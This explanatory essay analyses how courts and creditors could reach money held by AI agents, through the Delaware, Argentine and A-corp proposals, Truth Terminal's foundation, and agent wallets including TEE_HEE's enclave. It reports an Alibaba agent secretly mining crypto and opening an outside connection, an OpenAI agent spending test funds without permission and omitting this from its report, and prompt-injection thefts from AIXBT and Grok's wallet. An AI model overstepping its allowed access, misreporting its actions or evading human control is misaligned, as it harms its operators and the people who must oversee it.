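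Quinn reports that the bill was still a draft on 19 November 2026, and Spotlight Delaware expects legislators to introduce it next year. It needs a three-fifths majority in both chambers. It also faces opposition in Washington, where James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, asked Meyer on 26 October for documents on safety assessments and the industry's involvement. According to TechSpot, Comer warned that his inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do with AI.

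### Argentina's non-human corporation

Argentina's government sent its bill to Congress in May 2026. Muñoz's *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (2026) reports that the bill would replace the companies law in force since 1972 and add automated companies and DAOs. The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) describes a "non-human corporation" that could be run by AI agents or robots and could sign contracts and hold assets without having shareholders.

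Shareholders don't normally pay a company's debts, so a creditor wouldn't usually lose a source of payment if the company had no shareholders. But without shareholders, nobody would have a financial interest in watching what the agent did with the money. And if the company had paid out its profits before a lawsuit, the creditor would have no shareholder to recover them from.

The most autonomous version would be recorded on a blockchain and modelled on a DAO. According to the legal analyses that The Next Web cites, it would still need a human legal representative for any act that requires a person's signature. A court could question the representative or order them to sign over the company's land. The representative could do less to help a court reach the company's wealth if it were in crypto and they had never held the private key.

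The bill would also make a human promoter, the person who sets the company up, personally liable without limit for its obligations at formation. If the company rented servers on its first day and never paid, the supplier could pursue the promoter's house. A fraud two years later might not count as an obligation at formation. Creditors also couldn't recover more than the promoter owns, and a backer who expected trouble could recruit a promoter with no money.

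Directors would cover part of the gap because, according to one legal analysis, they would still have to answer for the conduct of any AI system they set up or oversaw. The bill would therefore be considerably stronger against a company with a director than against one with only its promoter and representative.

Where anti-money-laundering rules apply, the company would need a human compliance officer. This may be the most useful of the human roles, because the officer would have a reason to question a suspicious payment before the money left. But these rules cover only certain businesses, typically those that handle other people's money, such as banks and exchanges, so a company whose agent sells software might not need an officer.

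The bill was still in a Senate committee in August. Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, had defended it there on 24 June, arguing that there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). The debate then stalled until the government's allies revived it on 11 August (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*).

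Eight days later the committee was still examining the text. According to La Arena's *Bensusán cuestionó sociedades de IA* (2026), the committee's vice-chairman, Daniel Bensusán, objected that nobody would be responsible for harm caused by an AI company. His objection is overstated if the bill keeps its promoter and its rule on directors, but it may be accurate for a company that has no director and commits fraud long after formation.

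### The Algorithmic Corporation

Both bills leave open how to show that a particular agent's act belongs to a particular company. *How to Count AIs*, a March 2026 law article by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, tries to solve this problem. It points out that an agent can copy itself, pass work to other models and shut down its copies when the job is done. A victim may know that an AI caused the damage but not which one or whose it was.

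AIs would run the proposed Algorithmic Corporation, or A-corp, and humans would own it. The owners would have to disclose their ownership, and a sale would take effect only once it was on the public record. The A-corp could hold property in its own name, make contracts and go to court. Its owners would normally risk only what they had invested, though courts could still hold them personally liable if they had underfunded the company or used it for fraud.

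Digital credentials would connect the agent's acts to the company's property. The owners give a managing AI a master key, which proves its right to act for the A-corp. The manager can then issue narrower credentials to other AIs, such as permission to spend up to $100. When one of them places an order, the seller checks its credential against a public registry. If the credential is valid and covers the purchase, the order is legally the A-corp's, even if the AI that placed it went rogue. An unpaid seller knows which company to sue and can collect from that company's assets. The signed credentials also let an investigator trace an order back to the master key and the human owners.

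Arbel and colleagues expect the risk of losing property to discipline the agents themselves. An agent needs money and computing power for almost any goal, so confiscation would hinder it whether or not it minds being punished. This argument is plausible for an agent with a long-running business, but weaker for one that can achieve its goal with a single large theft, since it may have little use for the company afterwards. The argument rests on economic reasoning, and nobody has yet tested it on a working A-corp.

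The scheme would suit bank deposits and land better than bitcoin. If there was no valid credential, a bank could refuse a payment and a land registry could refuse to record a sale, but the bitcoin network would check only the private key. An unauthorised transfer might therefore move the coins even if it had no legal effect. A court could order a known recipient to return them, but that wouldn't help if they had gone to another address the agent controlled.

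An agent could also trade honestly with its credential and commit fraud without it. Under the proposal, an act legally counts as the A-corp's only if someone used its credential, so the victim might have no claim on the A-corp's assets. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that criminals could switch identities. They would eventually make registration compulsory for agents that take economically significant actions, and would require businesses to check credentials, perhaps with joint liability for those that don't.

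### The dispute over legal personhood

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that legal form creates "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". By contrast, The Next Web reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari criticises the Argentine plan, arguing that taking a clearly accountable human out of a company's decisions creates the liability gap that corporate law exists to prevent.

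Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had compared the plan to the Dutch East India Company. Harari replied that nothing the company did mattered more than its destruction of Jayakarta, a port it burned in 1619 before ruling the region as a private empire. He warned that Buenos Aires could become a "new Batavia", the name of the colonial city that replaced the port. The example is imperfect because the Dutch company had human directors throughout, and its victims' problem was that no court had power over it.

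Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop. As a point about software, this is consistent with all three proposals, which would make a company the legal person. Creditors can also seize a laptop even though it has no legal standing. His objection is stronger against an Argentine company with no shareholders, where there would be little practical difference between the company and the software running it.

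Milei replied that a defined legal category would make AI-run businesses easier to regulate, because the authorities could pursue a named entity instead of unaccountable software. He compares the new company with an anonymous agent, whereas Harari compares it with a business that has an accountable human in charge.

Whether an AIC helps a victim depends on what the victim could have recovered without it. Suppose an agent causes a $1 million loss. If a developer with $3 million ran the agent in her own name and was liable for the harm, the victim could recover everything. If she ran it through an AIC holding $200,000, the victim might recover only that much, unless a court made the member add capital. But if nobody could have identified the developer, the victim might have recovered nothing without the AIC, so $200,000 would be an improvement.

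But the developer of an anonymous agent is unlikely to register a company for it, which undermines Milei's reply as long as registration is voluntary. Harari's comparison also has a weakness, because a cautious developer can already set up an ordinary LLC and put very little money in it. An AIC with a real cash reserve would leave the victim better off than that LLC would. Delaware's form is therefore easiest to justify for developers who would have limited their liability anyway, and how well it protects victims depends on how high the state sets the minimum reserve.

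### State laws against AI personhood

Several states have moved in the opposite direction. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws denying legal personhood to AI, and North Dakota excluded AI from its general definition of a person in 2023. These laws would change little about seizing an agent's assets today, because no state treated AI as a person before. They mainly prevent judges and officials from treating it as one in the future. They also don't settle who owns the money in an agent's wallet, so a creditor would still have to find a person or company with a claim to it.

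They also would not clearly prevent AICs or A-corps, because these are companies with owners, and those states already treat companies as legal persons. Delaware's draft counts an AI agent as a "person" only where the word refers to the company's manager, and it gives the agent no property.

Ohio's pending bill would go further by also barring AI systems from leadership positions in a business, which would make an Ohio version of the AIC impossible. Ohio might not be able to object to a Delaware AIC doing business there, however, since courts normally leave a company's internal management to the state that formed it. An effective ban would preserve the human defendant Harari wants, but it would also push developers who insisted on an AI manager towards another state, or towards running the agent without a company.

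### Who would choose to register

A business that wants an AI manager can already use an ordinary LLC, which has no minimum cash requirement, state inspections or date by which it must close. With an AIC, Delaware could also exempt the business from rules that hindered it, and a member that kept the company properly funded would have some protection from the argument that the AI was simply acting as the member's agent. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who led the drafting, told Spotlight Delaware that the attraction is the chance to test an autonomous company with a liability shield. In return, the member would have to fund the reserve, keep the logs and accept that officials could shut the business down, and the AIC would owe $1,000 in tax each year.

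An honest business might accept those terms because they make its promises more credible. A landlord is more likely to sign a lease with an AI-run company if the company has cash in the bank and a member who must replenish it. The company then benefits from being easy to collect from, much as a borrower gets a cheaper loan by offering a house as security. An agent that intends to cheat people does not get this benefit, and the terms would expose it sooner.

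Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez warn that if AI-run businesses cannot be legally based in the United States, they will move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure. Anyone who found Delaware's terms too strict could still do the same. Delaware also has a financial reason to keep its terms lenient. Company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission that a new type of company would be a "huge benefit" to that income. A low minimum capital requirement would attract more companies but leave less money for their creditors to collect.

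Arbel and colleagues concede that voluntary registration won't be enough, because some agents will give false identities and some of the businesses they deal with will prefer not to ask. They propose making registration compulsory, which neither Delaware nor Argentina has proposed.

A backer could also register only part of the business. An AIC could hold the required reserve and sign the contracts, while the profits went to a crypto wallet in nobody's name. A creditor could use the AIC's bank records, and perhaps its log, to prove where the money had gone, but would still need someone with the private key to get it back.

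## Truth Terminal: an AI's fortune held by a person and a foundation

Truth Terminal is a chatbot that became known in 2024 as the first AI millionaire. Nobody had formed a company for it. Its creator, the New Zealand researcher Andy Ayrey, at first controlled its crypto wallet himself, and in early 2025 he announced that a foundation held it. A court could have given orders to Ayrey at first and to the foundation later, so the fortune was much easier to reach than one controlled by the AI alone would have been.

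### How the money arrived

Ayrey made Truth Terminal by training the language model Llama on about 500 bizarre conversations between copies of another model, Claude, according to *Truth Terminal a reconstruction of events*, a timeline on the forum LessWrong. In June 2024 he connected it to an account on X, where it posted jokes about the obscene internet meme goatse and a mock religion based on it. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen started talking to the bot in July. According to Blake Dodge's 2025 profile of Ayrey for the online publication Pirate Wires, the bot asked for money for a new processor, "AI tunings" and "financial security", and Andreessen offered $50,000 in bitcoin.

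*Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024) describes this as a grant to the bot. In law it was probably a gift to Ayrey, since software can't own property. That fits the LessWrong timeline, which has the money going to Ayrey's own wallet. But the Daily Dot reported that 0.866 bitcoin had gone "to the bot—or to Ayrey" and that it was unclear who controlled the wallet.

Most of the fortune came from tokens that other people created. On 10 October 2024 the bot posted about a fictional species, Goatseus Maximus. Within about an hour, an X user was promoting GOAT, a new token that an anonymous developer had named after the species. Ayrey asked the bot that night whether it endorsed the token, and twelve minutes later it replied that it did. Three days later he said that the bot had helped promote GOAT but had not launched it, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Creator* (2024).

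People then sent tokens to the bot's wallet, which anyone could do because its address was public. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal’s largest holding* compares the wallet to a billboard. Someone selling a new token could send some to the bot, and everyone watching the wallet would see the token's name. By late October the wallet held more than 300 kinds of token, most of them worthless.

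### What the figures count

Published figures for the fortune range from about $650,000 to more than $1 billion, mainly because they measure different things. The largest are market capitalisations, the price of one token multiplied by the number in existence. GOAT's market capitalisation peaked at $1.3 billion, according to Dodge, but Truth Terminal held only about 0.2% of the supply. On 15 October 2024, Arkham's *Terminal Of Truths* (2024) valued the wallet at about $656,000, including 1.93 million GOAT worth about $635,000.

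Later that month the bot's fans created another token, SCOOP, and sent the wallet a large share of it. Blockworks valued that holding at more than $7 million one morning and $4.4 million later that day. A creditor could not have collected either sum, because selling so much of a new token at once would have made its price collapse.

Fartcoin, a token inspired by the bot's posts, was worth far more. CoinGape's *Truth Terminal’s Fartcoin Soars 62,400%, Hits $25M Holdings* valued the bot's share at $25 million when all Fartcoin was worth $873 million. Index.vn's *AI bot that posts unusual content receives $50,000 in Bitcoin* valued the whole wallet at $40 million, of which only $1.5 million was GOAT. The article dates that total to April 2024, which must be wrong because Andreessen had not yet sent his gift. Its headline puts the total six months after the gift, in about January 2025, which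 is plausible. Fartcoin's market capitalisation reached $2.4 billion that month, and at that price the bot's original holding would have been worth almost $70 million.

By 2026 Fartcoin had fallen 92% from its peak, according to Rabbit's *What Is Fartcoin?*, so the original holding would have been worth less than $6 million. A creditor who froze the coins in January 2025 and won the lawsuit a year later could have lost most of the money even if nobody moved the coins. For memecoins, a creditor would do better to ask the court for an early sale than for a freeze alone.

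### Who controlled the wallet

On 21 October 2024, Ayrey wrote on X that he managed the wallet and would transfer it to a legal entity, a "trust or similar", according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*. He also promised not to touch its tokens until there was a transparent way of deciding what to do with them. Blockworks reported that month that the bot could request payments but could not sign transactions, so a human had to make them.

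The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token* reports that Ayrey also held 1.25 million GOAT of his own, worth about $490,000, and had not traded any. If a creditor had sued him then, the court would probably have started by treating both his tokens and the bot's as his property. He would have had to show why the bot's wallet should be treated differently, and his statement that he managed it would have been evidence against him.

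Ayrey also had some control over what the bot published. He told Agnew, in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, that he selects among the branches of its output, and in the Pirate Wires profile he mentions things "that I don't let Truth Terminal tweet". However, The Defiant quotes him as saying that it "writes all of its own tweets". If a buyer of GOAT sued over a misleading post, the first two remarks would help to show that Ayrey had a role in what the bot posted.

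In these statements Ayrey accepted responsibility for looking after the wallet, but not legal liability for what the bot promoted. He presented his refusal to trade as a matter of conscience, writing that using his inside knowledge would go against "my integrity and broader mission", according to IQ.wiki's *Andy Ayrey*. A court wouldn't need him to accept liability. An American court would probably start from the law on electronic agents, which generally attributes a program's acts to the person who uses it.

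### The Truth Collective

In January 2025 Ayrey announced that a foundation, the Truth Collective, held the bot's wallets and intellectual property. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025) reports that the foundation had enough money to hire a team, give grants and buy computer chips. Its task was to protect Truth Terminal from outside interference and help the bot pursue its current aims. Ayrey had also recruited a council of humans to serve as "agents, advocates, and training data", according to CoinGape's *GOAT Price Pumps 16% As Truth Terminal Dumps FARTCOIN For Goatseus Maximus*.

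Dodge describes the foundation as a way for the AI to enter into contracts with the help of human custodians, but the foundation is the legal party to any such contract. If the foundation rented servers at the bot's request and then didn't pay, the supplier would sue it and collect from its property.

The most publicly documented decision is the sale of part of the wallet's Fartcoin. In early January Ayrey and a finance committee discussed how to manage the wallet without disrupting the market. They accepted an anonymous buyer's offer on condition that the buyer would not resell the tokens in a way that moved the price. The sale went through on 21 January, and they spent some of the proceeds on more GOAT. Jacob (2025), in *FARTCOIN Crashes After $25M Sell-Off, Trust in Terminal of Truths Shaken*, puts the sale at $25 million, the same figure CoinGape had earlier given for the entire holding.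 Both could be right, because the price had risen in between.

Index.vn reports that Ayrey discusses spending with the bot, but ChainCatcher reports that he and the committee decided to sell. A court that wanted to stop the next sale would address its order to them.

Ayrey called the foundation a short-term measure, a kind of "guardianship or conservatorship". According to Coinlive, the final goal was a "sovereign, independent entity" that answers only to its own expectations. The comparison with conservatorship is loose. A court appoints a conservator to manage someone else's property, usually that of an adult who cannot manage it, and can replace a conservator who steals. Truth Terminal never owned the property, and Ayrey set up the foundation himself. Index.vn's comparison with a child star's trust fund has the same defect, because the child, unlike Truth Terminal, will grow up and can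 then sue whoever wasted the money.

Truth Terminal was still some way from the goal of independence when Dodge's profile appeared in 2025. Ayrey hoped it would eventually become an investor and join the board of his research lab. Unless the law changes, the foundation could make the bot independent in practice only by giving it sole possession of the keys, which would remove the human whom a court can now order to pay.

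Neither ChainCatcher nor CoinGape names the country where Ayrey registered the foundation. A creditor would need to find out, because that country's courts have the most direct power over the foundation and its law determines who can remove the council.

### Why an AI cannot be a beneficiary

Ayrey had first mentioned a trust. If a trustee holding $1 million for a child spends it on a boat for himself, the child can sue through an adult and make him repay the money. If nobody could sue, nobody could hold the trustee to his promise. Common-law courts have therefore generally refused to uphold a private trust that has no beneficiary to enforce it. Charitable trusts are an exception because a public official can enforce them.

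An AI fails this test because it cannot go to court. If Ayrey had spent the wallet's funds on a house in November 2024, Truth Terminal could not have sued him. For the same reason, he couldn't easily have told his own creditors that he was holding the coins in trust for the bot. A court that rejected such a trust would have had to decide whether the coins were Ayrey's or should go back to the people who sent them. Andreessen might have had an argument for getting his bitcoin back, but the anonymous senders of memecoins would have had a much weaker one, since many had sent them as advertising.

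The law already lets people leave money in trust for something that cannot sue, such as a pet. The Uniform Trust Code, a model statute that most American states have adopted in some form, allows a trust for an animal and lets the trust deed or a court appoint a human to enforce it. The code also allows a trust for a non-charitable purpose, normally for up to 21 years. A court can reduce such a trust if it holds more money than the purpose needs. Delaware and several offshore centres, including the Cayman Islands, allow purpose trusts to last indefinitely.

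A donor could therefore leave $1 million in trust to keep Truth Terminal running and pay for projects it proposes. The AI would be the subject of the trust, like a dog in a pet trust, and not its beneficiary. If the trustee stopped paying the hosting bill, the human enforcer could sue but the AI could not, so a donor who didn't trust the trustee would have to rely on the enforcer.

A foundation avoids the problem of the missing beneficiary because it owns its property outright. Mondaq's *Can I put my crypto in a trust or foundation* describes a foundation as an incorporated entity with a council and bylaws but no owners. It argues that foundations often suit crypto better than trusts, because trustees' strict duties to act independently and prudently are awkward to meet with volatile coins. A cautious trustee would probably have sold nearly all the Fartcoin in January 2025 and bought safer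 assets, whereas the Truth Collective sold part of it and bought GOAT.

The duty to act independently also limits how far a trustee can defer to software. A trustee who pays whatever a chatbot requests may breach this duty unless the trust deed clearly requires it. A foundation's founder can write such deference into the charter, but council members would still have to refuse an unlawful payment.

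Neither arrangement puts the property beyond the reach of people the AI has harmed. They would have to show that the foundation or the trustee was liable, perhaps for operating the bot or for a contract made on its behalf. Reaching the property would be harder if only Ayrey was liable, since a foundation doesn't normally pay its founder's debts. They could still try to undo the transfer if he had given the coins away to escape a claim, or argue that the foundation was only his nominee. That argument would be stronger if he had ignored the finance committee whenever he liked.

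### Ordering the holder to hand it over

A judge can order an AI's trustee to pay without deciding what the AI deserves, because the trustee legally owns the property. If a foundation holds the property, the judge can order the members of its council, who can act for it, to pay. The order could require the trustee or council members to transfer a certain number of coins to a court-appointed receiver by a set date. If they refuse, they are in contempt, and the judge can fine them for each day of delay or jail them until they comply. The AI's wishes are no defence, even if the trust deed requires the trustee to follow them.

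Judges are suspicious of people who made themselves unable to obey a court order. In *FTC v. Affordable Media* (1999), the US Federal Trade Commission accused a couple of running a telemarketing fraud. The couple had put millions of dollars in a Cook Islands trust. When a court ordered them to bring the money back, the terms of the trust removed them as trustees, and the foreign trustee refused to return it. The court held the couple in contempt, and an appeals court upheld the ruling because it did not believe they had lost control of the money.

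The same reasoning could apply to someone who puts an AI's coins in a foreign foundation but keeps the right to replace its council. A court with power over the founder could order her to use that right. If she has kept no powers, the creditor must go to a court where the council members live or where the foundation is registered. This can be slow, and some countries make it slow on purpose.

Coins in a foundation are therefore safest when the people who can move them live in a country that won't enforce a seizure order. The same is true of money hidden for a human, and the AI's involvement adds no protection as long as humans hold the keys.

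### Hired and persuaded proxies

An AI agent could also find a person to hold its assets who had no part in creating it. Ayrey told Agnew that the bot had persuaded him to act on its behalf through "the sheer force of its humor and stickiness". He was half joking, and he had his own reasons to help, including a research project and his own GOAT tokens. But other people also gave the bot tokens and attention without a contract or salary. An agent with money could hire someone to open an account and forward payments.

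Courts have long dealt with people who hold property for somebody else, and they look more at how the parties behave than at the name on the account. Suppose a nurse who earns $60,000 a year has $2 million in crypto that she paid nothing for, never spends on herself, and moves only when she gets messages telling her to. If the messages come from her brother, who is being sued, a judge could infer that the coins are really his and let his creditors take them.

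If the messages come from an AI agent, the same evidence does not give the creditors another owner to pursue, because the agent cannot own the coins or owe a debt. They therefore cannot get a judgment against it to enforce against property the nurse holds. Proving that she only followed the agent's orders might help her deny that she owes anything. A creditor would usually do better to argue that the coins belong to the nurse and that she used the agent, so that its acts count as hers.

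That argument could fail for an ordinary debt. If a supplier sold the agent computing time, the nurse might never have heard of the contract or had any say in it. A fraud victim has a stronger case because he can trace his own money into her account and ask for it back. She would have to return it even if she didn't know about the fraud, unless she had received it honestly in exchange for something of value. Prosecutors can also seek forfeiture of the coins without convicting her.

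Federal forfeiture law protects innocent owners, but its definition of an owner excludes "a nominee who exercises no dominion or control over the property". To claim the coins, the nurse would have to show that she had real control over them, and the more control she had, the harder it would be to blame the agent for what happened. If she admitted that she had no real control, she would lose the coins but might avoid prison.

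Her knowledge matters much more in a criminal trial. Someone who forwards money that she knows comes from fraud can be guilty of money laundering whether a human or an AI sends the instructions. Prosecutors must prove what she knew, so she usually isn't guilty if she honestly believed she was doing bookkeeping for a remote employer, though they could still take the money in her account.

Investigators lose a witness when the party behind the nominee is software. They normally question the real owner, search his home or offer him a lighter sentence if he says where the rest of the money is. An AI agent cannot testify under oath, and the threat of prison doesn't affect it. Investigators could question the same model, but its answer might be made up. But an agent has to send its instructions somehow, often in writing, so the messages on the nurse's phone could be better evidence than a reluctant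 brother's memory.

The nurse may also give up the money more readily than a person who holds money for a drug gang, who may fear the gang more than the judge. An agent could threaten her too, or pay someone to do it, but many agents would have no means of doing either. She could also keep the coins, since the agent has no right to sue for them. An agent that planned for these risks would avoid giving one person $2 million.

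It might instead give 400 people $5,000 each. That would limit what any one of them could steal, but a contested court case to recover $5,000 can easily cost more than that, so a private creditor would probably give up. Banks and exchanges could do more, since they can look for hundreds of customers who receive similar sums and forward the money on similar instructions, and they can block the accounts without first suing each customer.

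## Agents that sign their own transactions: hosted wallets and keys locked in hardware

An AI agent that signs its own crypto payments doesn't need a nominee, because the software can use the private key itself. To seize the money, a court has to find someone else who can move it. This is usually easy, since most agents run on a developer's computers and the developer can access the key. A wallet company may also be able to refuse or redirect payments. Seizure is harder when the key exists only inside hardware designed to keep everyone out, including the machine's owner.

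### Agents on a developer's systems

In February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave his agent Lobstar Wilde an X account and a wallet with $50,000 worth of the cryptocurrency solana, according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*. Strangers then created a token named after the agent, sent 5% of the supply to its wallet and directed the token's trading fees there too.

In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash, writing as pashpashpash, blames the mistaken transfer on a software crash. After he restarted the agent, its memory had no record of the strangers' gift. A man on X asked it for 4 solana, about $320, for his uncle's tetanus treatment, and it bought about $300 worth of its own token to send him. It checked its balance only after the purchase, mistook all 52 million tokens for the ones it had just bought, and sent them. Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally”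 Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* reports instead that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens and sent a thousand times as many.

Pash valued the tokens at $450,000 and Finance Magnates at $250,000, but the recipient got only about $40,000 when he sold them about 15 minutes later. Pash set up the wallet, so he would be the natural person to claim the money back. American law generally lets someone who transfers property by mistake recover it, unless the recipient has innocently spent it or otherwise changed his position. The recipient could argue that the tokens were a gift, because Pash had told the agent to do whatever it wanted and the agent often gave tokens to people who asked. Pash could reply that nobody had decided to give away the whole balance. Finance Magnates found no sign that anyone had reversed the transfer.

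Pash doesn't say where he kept the private key, but he created the wallet and ran the software, so he could very probably use the key. By the end of that weekend, trading fees had brought the wallet's balance to more than $300,000. If Pash had owed a creditor that much, a judge could have ordered him to pay the debt from the wallet, whatever the agent planned to do with the money.

AIXBT, an agent that comments on crypto markets, lost about 55 ether, then worth about $100,000, on 18 March 2025. Marino and Juels attribute the loss to commands that an attacker injected into the agent. But the agent's overseer, 0rxbt, said that the attacker had broken into a dashboard and that the losses were "not a result of agent manipulation", according to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025). The attacker apparently then used two malicious replies from the dashboard to make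 the agent send the ether.

The Block describes the lost "simu wallet" as a simulation wallet for model portfolios. The name could instead refer to Simulacrum, which FSInsight's *Empyreal* (2024) describes as a product that carries out blockchain transactions from social media posts. That would explain how two replies could move money, and another company might then have been able to refuse the transfers.

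In either case, the team paused the dashboard, changed servers and moved its keys to prevent further theft. People who can move an agent's keys can also obey an order to hand over its money, so a court could have reached AIXBT, though perhaps not the thief. The wallet's owner had an ordinary claim against the thief but would have had to identify him or intercept the ether at an exchange, and The Block's report that day mentions no recovery. Investors in the AIXBT token, which fell by more than 21%, would have had a weaker claim because the thief took nothing of theirs.

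A research agent at Alibaba, ROME, mined cryptocurrency without being given a wallet or asked to mine, and its tasks didn't require it. Mining means earning new coins by doing computations for a blockchain. *Let It Flow* (2025), by the team that trained ROME, describes how the company's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers early one morning. The team first suspected a break-in or a misconfigured network. When it compared the times of the alerts with the training logs, it found that the agent had been running the code responsible and, among other things, had used the company's processors for mining.

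Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) and Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) both call the mining an attempt, and Semafor adds that the alarms led to a halt. The team's own account doesn't identify a coin, an amount or an address that received anything, so there may have been nothing to recover except the cost of the wasted computing.

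If the agent did earn coins, Alibaba would have the best claim to them, because it owned the processors. Alibaba would still need the private key for the receiving address. The training logs might contain the key if the agent created it during a run. But in one episode the agent opened a connection from an Alibaba server to an outside computer, and the key could have gone there. Investigators would then have to find whoever owned or rented that computer.

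Investigators who ask only the agent what it has spent may get an incomplete answer. *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that an OpenAI research agent spent test crypto without permission and left the spending out of its report. A public blockchain is better evidence of what an agent has paid, if investigators know the agent's wallet address.

### Wallets that another company runs

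Some agents use a wallet service, which can act as an intermediary between an agent and its coins, much as an exchange does. On 4 May 2026 a thief took tokens worth $155,000 to $200,000 from a wallet assigned to Grok, xAI's chatbot. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, the wallet came from Bankr, a service whose bot makes payments that people request in posts on X. The thief reportedly posted a payment request in Morse code. Grok translated it in a public reply, and Bankr's bot mistook the translation for an order from Grok.

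Bankr's developer said that 80% of the money had been returned and that the token's community would discuss the rest. Far more was recovered than in the other cases, but the recovery depended on cooperation after the theft rather than on a court. If the thief had kept everything, the victim would have had the same problem as AIXBT's owner.

Reaching money that was still in the wallet would have been easier. The developer said that whoever controls an X account controls its Bankr wallet, and that staff at Bankr and xAI do not control the wallet. A judge would probably question this, because Grok's account presumably belongs to xAI, which could log in and request a payment. Bankr could also stop payments. An earlier version of its bot ignored Grok's replies. Bankr lost that protection in a rewrite, then added a stronger block after the theft. A court could order Bankr to use that block to freeze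 the wallet.

More elaborate services keep the key away from both the agent and the developer. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes Turnkey, which stores keys in secure enclaves and signs a payment only if it satisfies the customer's rules. Suppose a developer lets her agent spend up to $1,000 a day with five approved suppliers. The agent can't send $100,000 to a new address, even if an attacker persuades it to try. To seize the $100,000, a judge can order the developer to add a court-appointed receiver to the approved list and raise the limit. If the developer has fled, the judge can order the service to stop signing, but the service might be unable to send the coins by itself.

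Such a service therefore leaves a human customer in control, even though nobody can simply read the key. An agent's developers can also use an enclave to give up their own control.

### TEE_HEE: a key that nobody else has

Developers from the AI company Nous Research and the crypto organisations Flashbots and Teleport built TEE_HEE to show that an AI could run an X account and an Ethereum wallet with no human secretly in charge. They contrasted it with Truth Terminal, whose human handlers could always post or pay in its place. Nobody can check whether a person has forgotten a password, so a promise to forget it wouldn't have ruled out human control.

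TEE_HEE runs in an Intel version of a secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE). *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes how the processor checks the enclave's code before starting it and prevents the computer's operating system from reading its memory.

With an ordinary wallet, a developer can create the private key, copy it and give it to her agent. TEE_HEE's program created its own key after starting inside the enclave. It could publish the matching address so that people could send it ether, but the code never sent the key out. If the design worked as described, no human ever saw the key.

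Outsiders can check the design through remote attestation. The processor produces a signed certificate containing a fingerprint of the software in the enclave, and a chain of signatures connects the certificate to Intel. Anyone can download the published code, calculate its fingerprint and compare it with the one in the certificate. If they match, the published code is the code that is running. Someone still has to read the code to check that it keeps the key private, because attestation would work equally well for a program that sent its key to the developer. The announcement still had "TODO" in place of links to two of the necessary software images, which made TEE_HEE harder to check than it should have been.

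The developers also locked themselves out of the agent's accounts. They gave the enclave the password to an email account with no recovery options, and the program changed the password to one they didn't know. It also changed the X account's password, then removed any linked phone number and ended every open session. The machine has no remote login. According to Nous Research, an administrator can influence it only by stopping it.

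Nous Research calls the result "exclusive ownership" and argues that property is whatever one can independently defend. Legally, this is only control, not ownership, but if a judge awarded the coins to a creditor, someone would still have to deliver them.

TEE_HEE's enclave protects its ether much better than its X account. The company X can suspend the account or give it to someone else without the password, but no company has a similar power over ether.

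### Who could still be compelled

A court would probably start with the host, the person or company that runs the machine. Nous Research acknowledges that its developers could shut down the single machine that runs TEE_HEE. Disconnecting the network cable might be wiser, because the agent could no longer send payments to the blockchain, but the key would stay in the machine's memory while the court looked for a way to get it. The host couldn't read the key in either case.

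A recovery rule could give the court someone better placed to comply with an order. TEE_HEE's code reveals its account credentials to the administrator seven days after launch. Nous Research describes this as a way to recover the X account or give it to another AI, and doesn't mention the wallet's key. If the rule covers the key, a judge could order the administrator to hand it over after those seven days, but otherwise the administrator recovers only the X account and the ether stays in the wallet.

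Anyone who can replace an agent's program without erasing its key can also add an instruction to send its coins to a receiver. Some developers give up this power because users may not trust an agent that its creator can rewrite. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes an agent on the Solana blockchain whose developers, on 2 August 2026, irreversibly gave up the power to change its on-chain programs. After that date, nobody could have obeyed a court order to alter its rules.

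The hardware maker's options are less clear. Intel never receives TEE_HEE's key, so it can't hand it over. In principle it could falsely certify a machine as a genuine enclave, which would help if the agent's code were written to copy its key to any machine with a valid certificate. Intel would have good reason to resist an order to do this, since its customers pay for certificates they can trust. In 2016 a judge in California ordered Apple to write software to help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the government dropped it after getting into the phone another way, so no appeals court decided how far such orders can go.

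Investigators might also be able to break into the enclave. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey from the cryptocurrency research group IC3, warn that enclaves may be vulnerable even if the cryptography is sound, and that users have to trust that whoever created an enclave didn't keep a copy of its private key. In 2025 academic researchers extracted secret keys from Intel's enclaves with less than $1,000 of equipment. They needed physical access to the machine, which police with a warrant would have. But investigators would generally have to switch the server off before attaching such equipment, which could destroy a key that existed only in working memory.

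The supplier of the AI model can also influence what an agent does. TEE_HEE keeps its memory and accounts in the enclave but sends its questions to an outside service, OpenRouter, which passes them to a language model. Nous Research admits that it has to trust OpenRouter to do this faithfully. A court could order OpenRouter to cut the agent off. It might also order the service to return answers that would lead the agent to send its ether to a receiver, although no established procedure covers this.

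Officials could also try to persuade the agent to send them the money. The thief in the Grok case got his money with a public post, without obtaining a private key. An enclave would not have prevented this, because it protects the key from theft but doesn't stop the agent from signing a transaction it shouldn't. But a court couldn't rely on persuasion, because the agent might refuse, its code might cap each payment, and a clumsy attempt could prompt it to move the money elsewhere.

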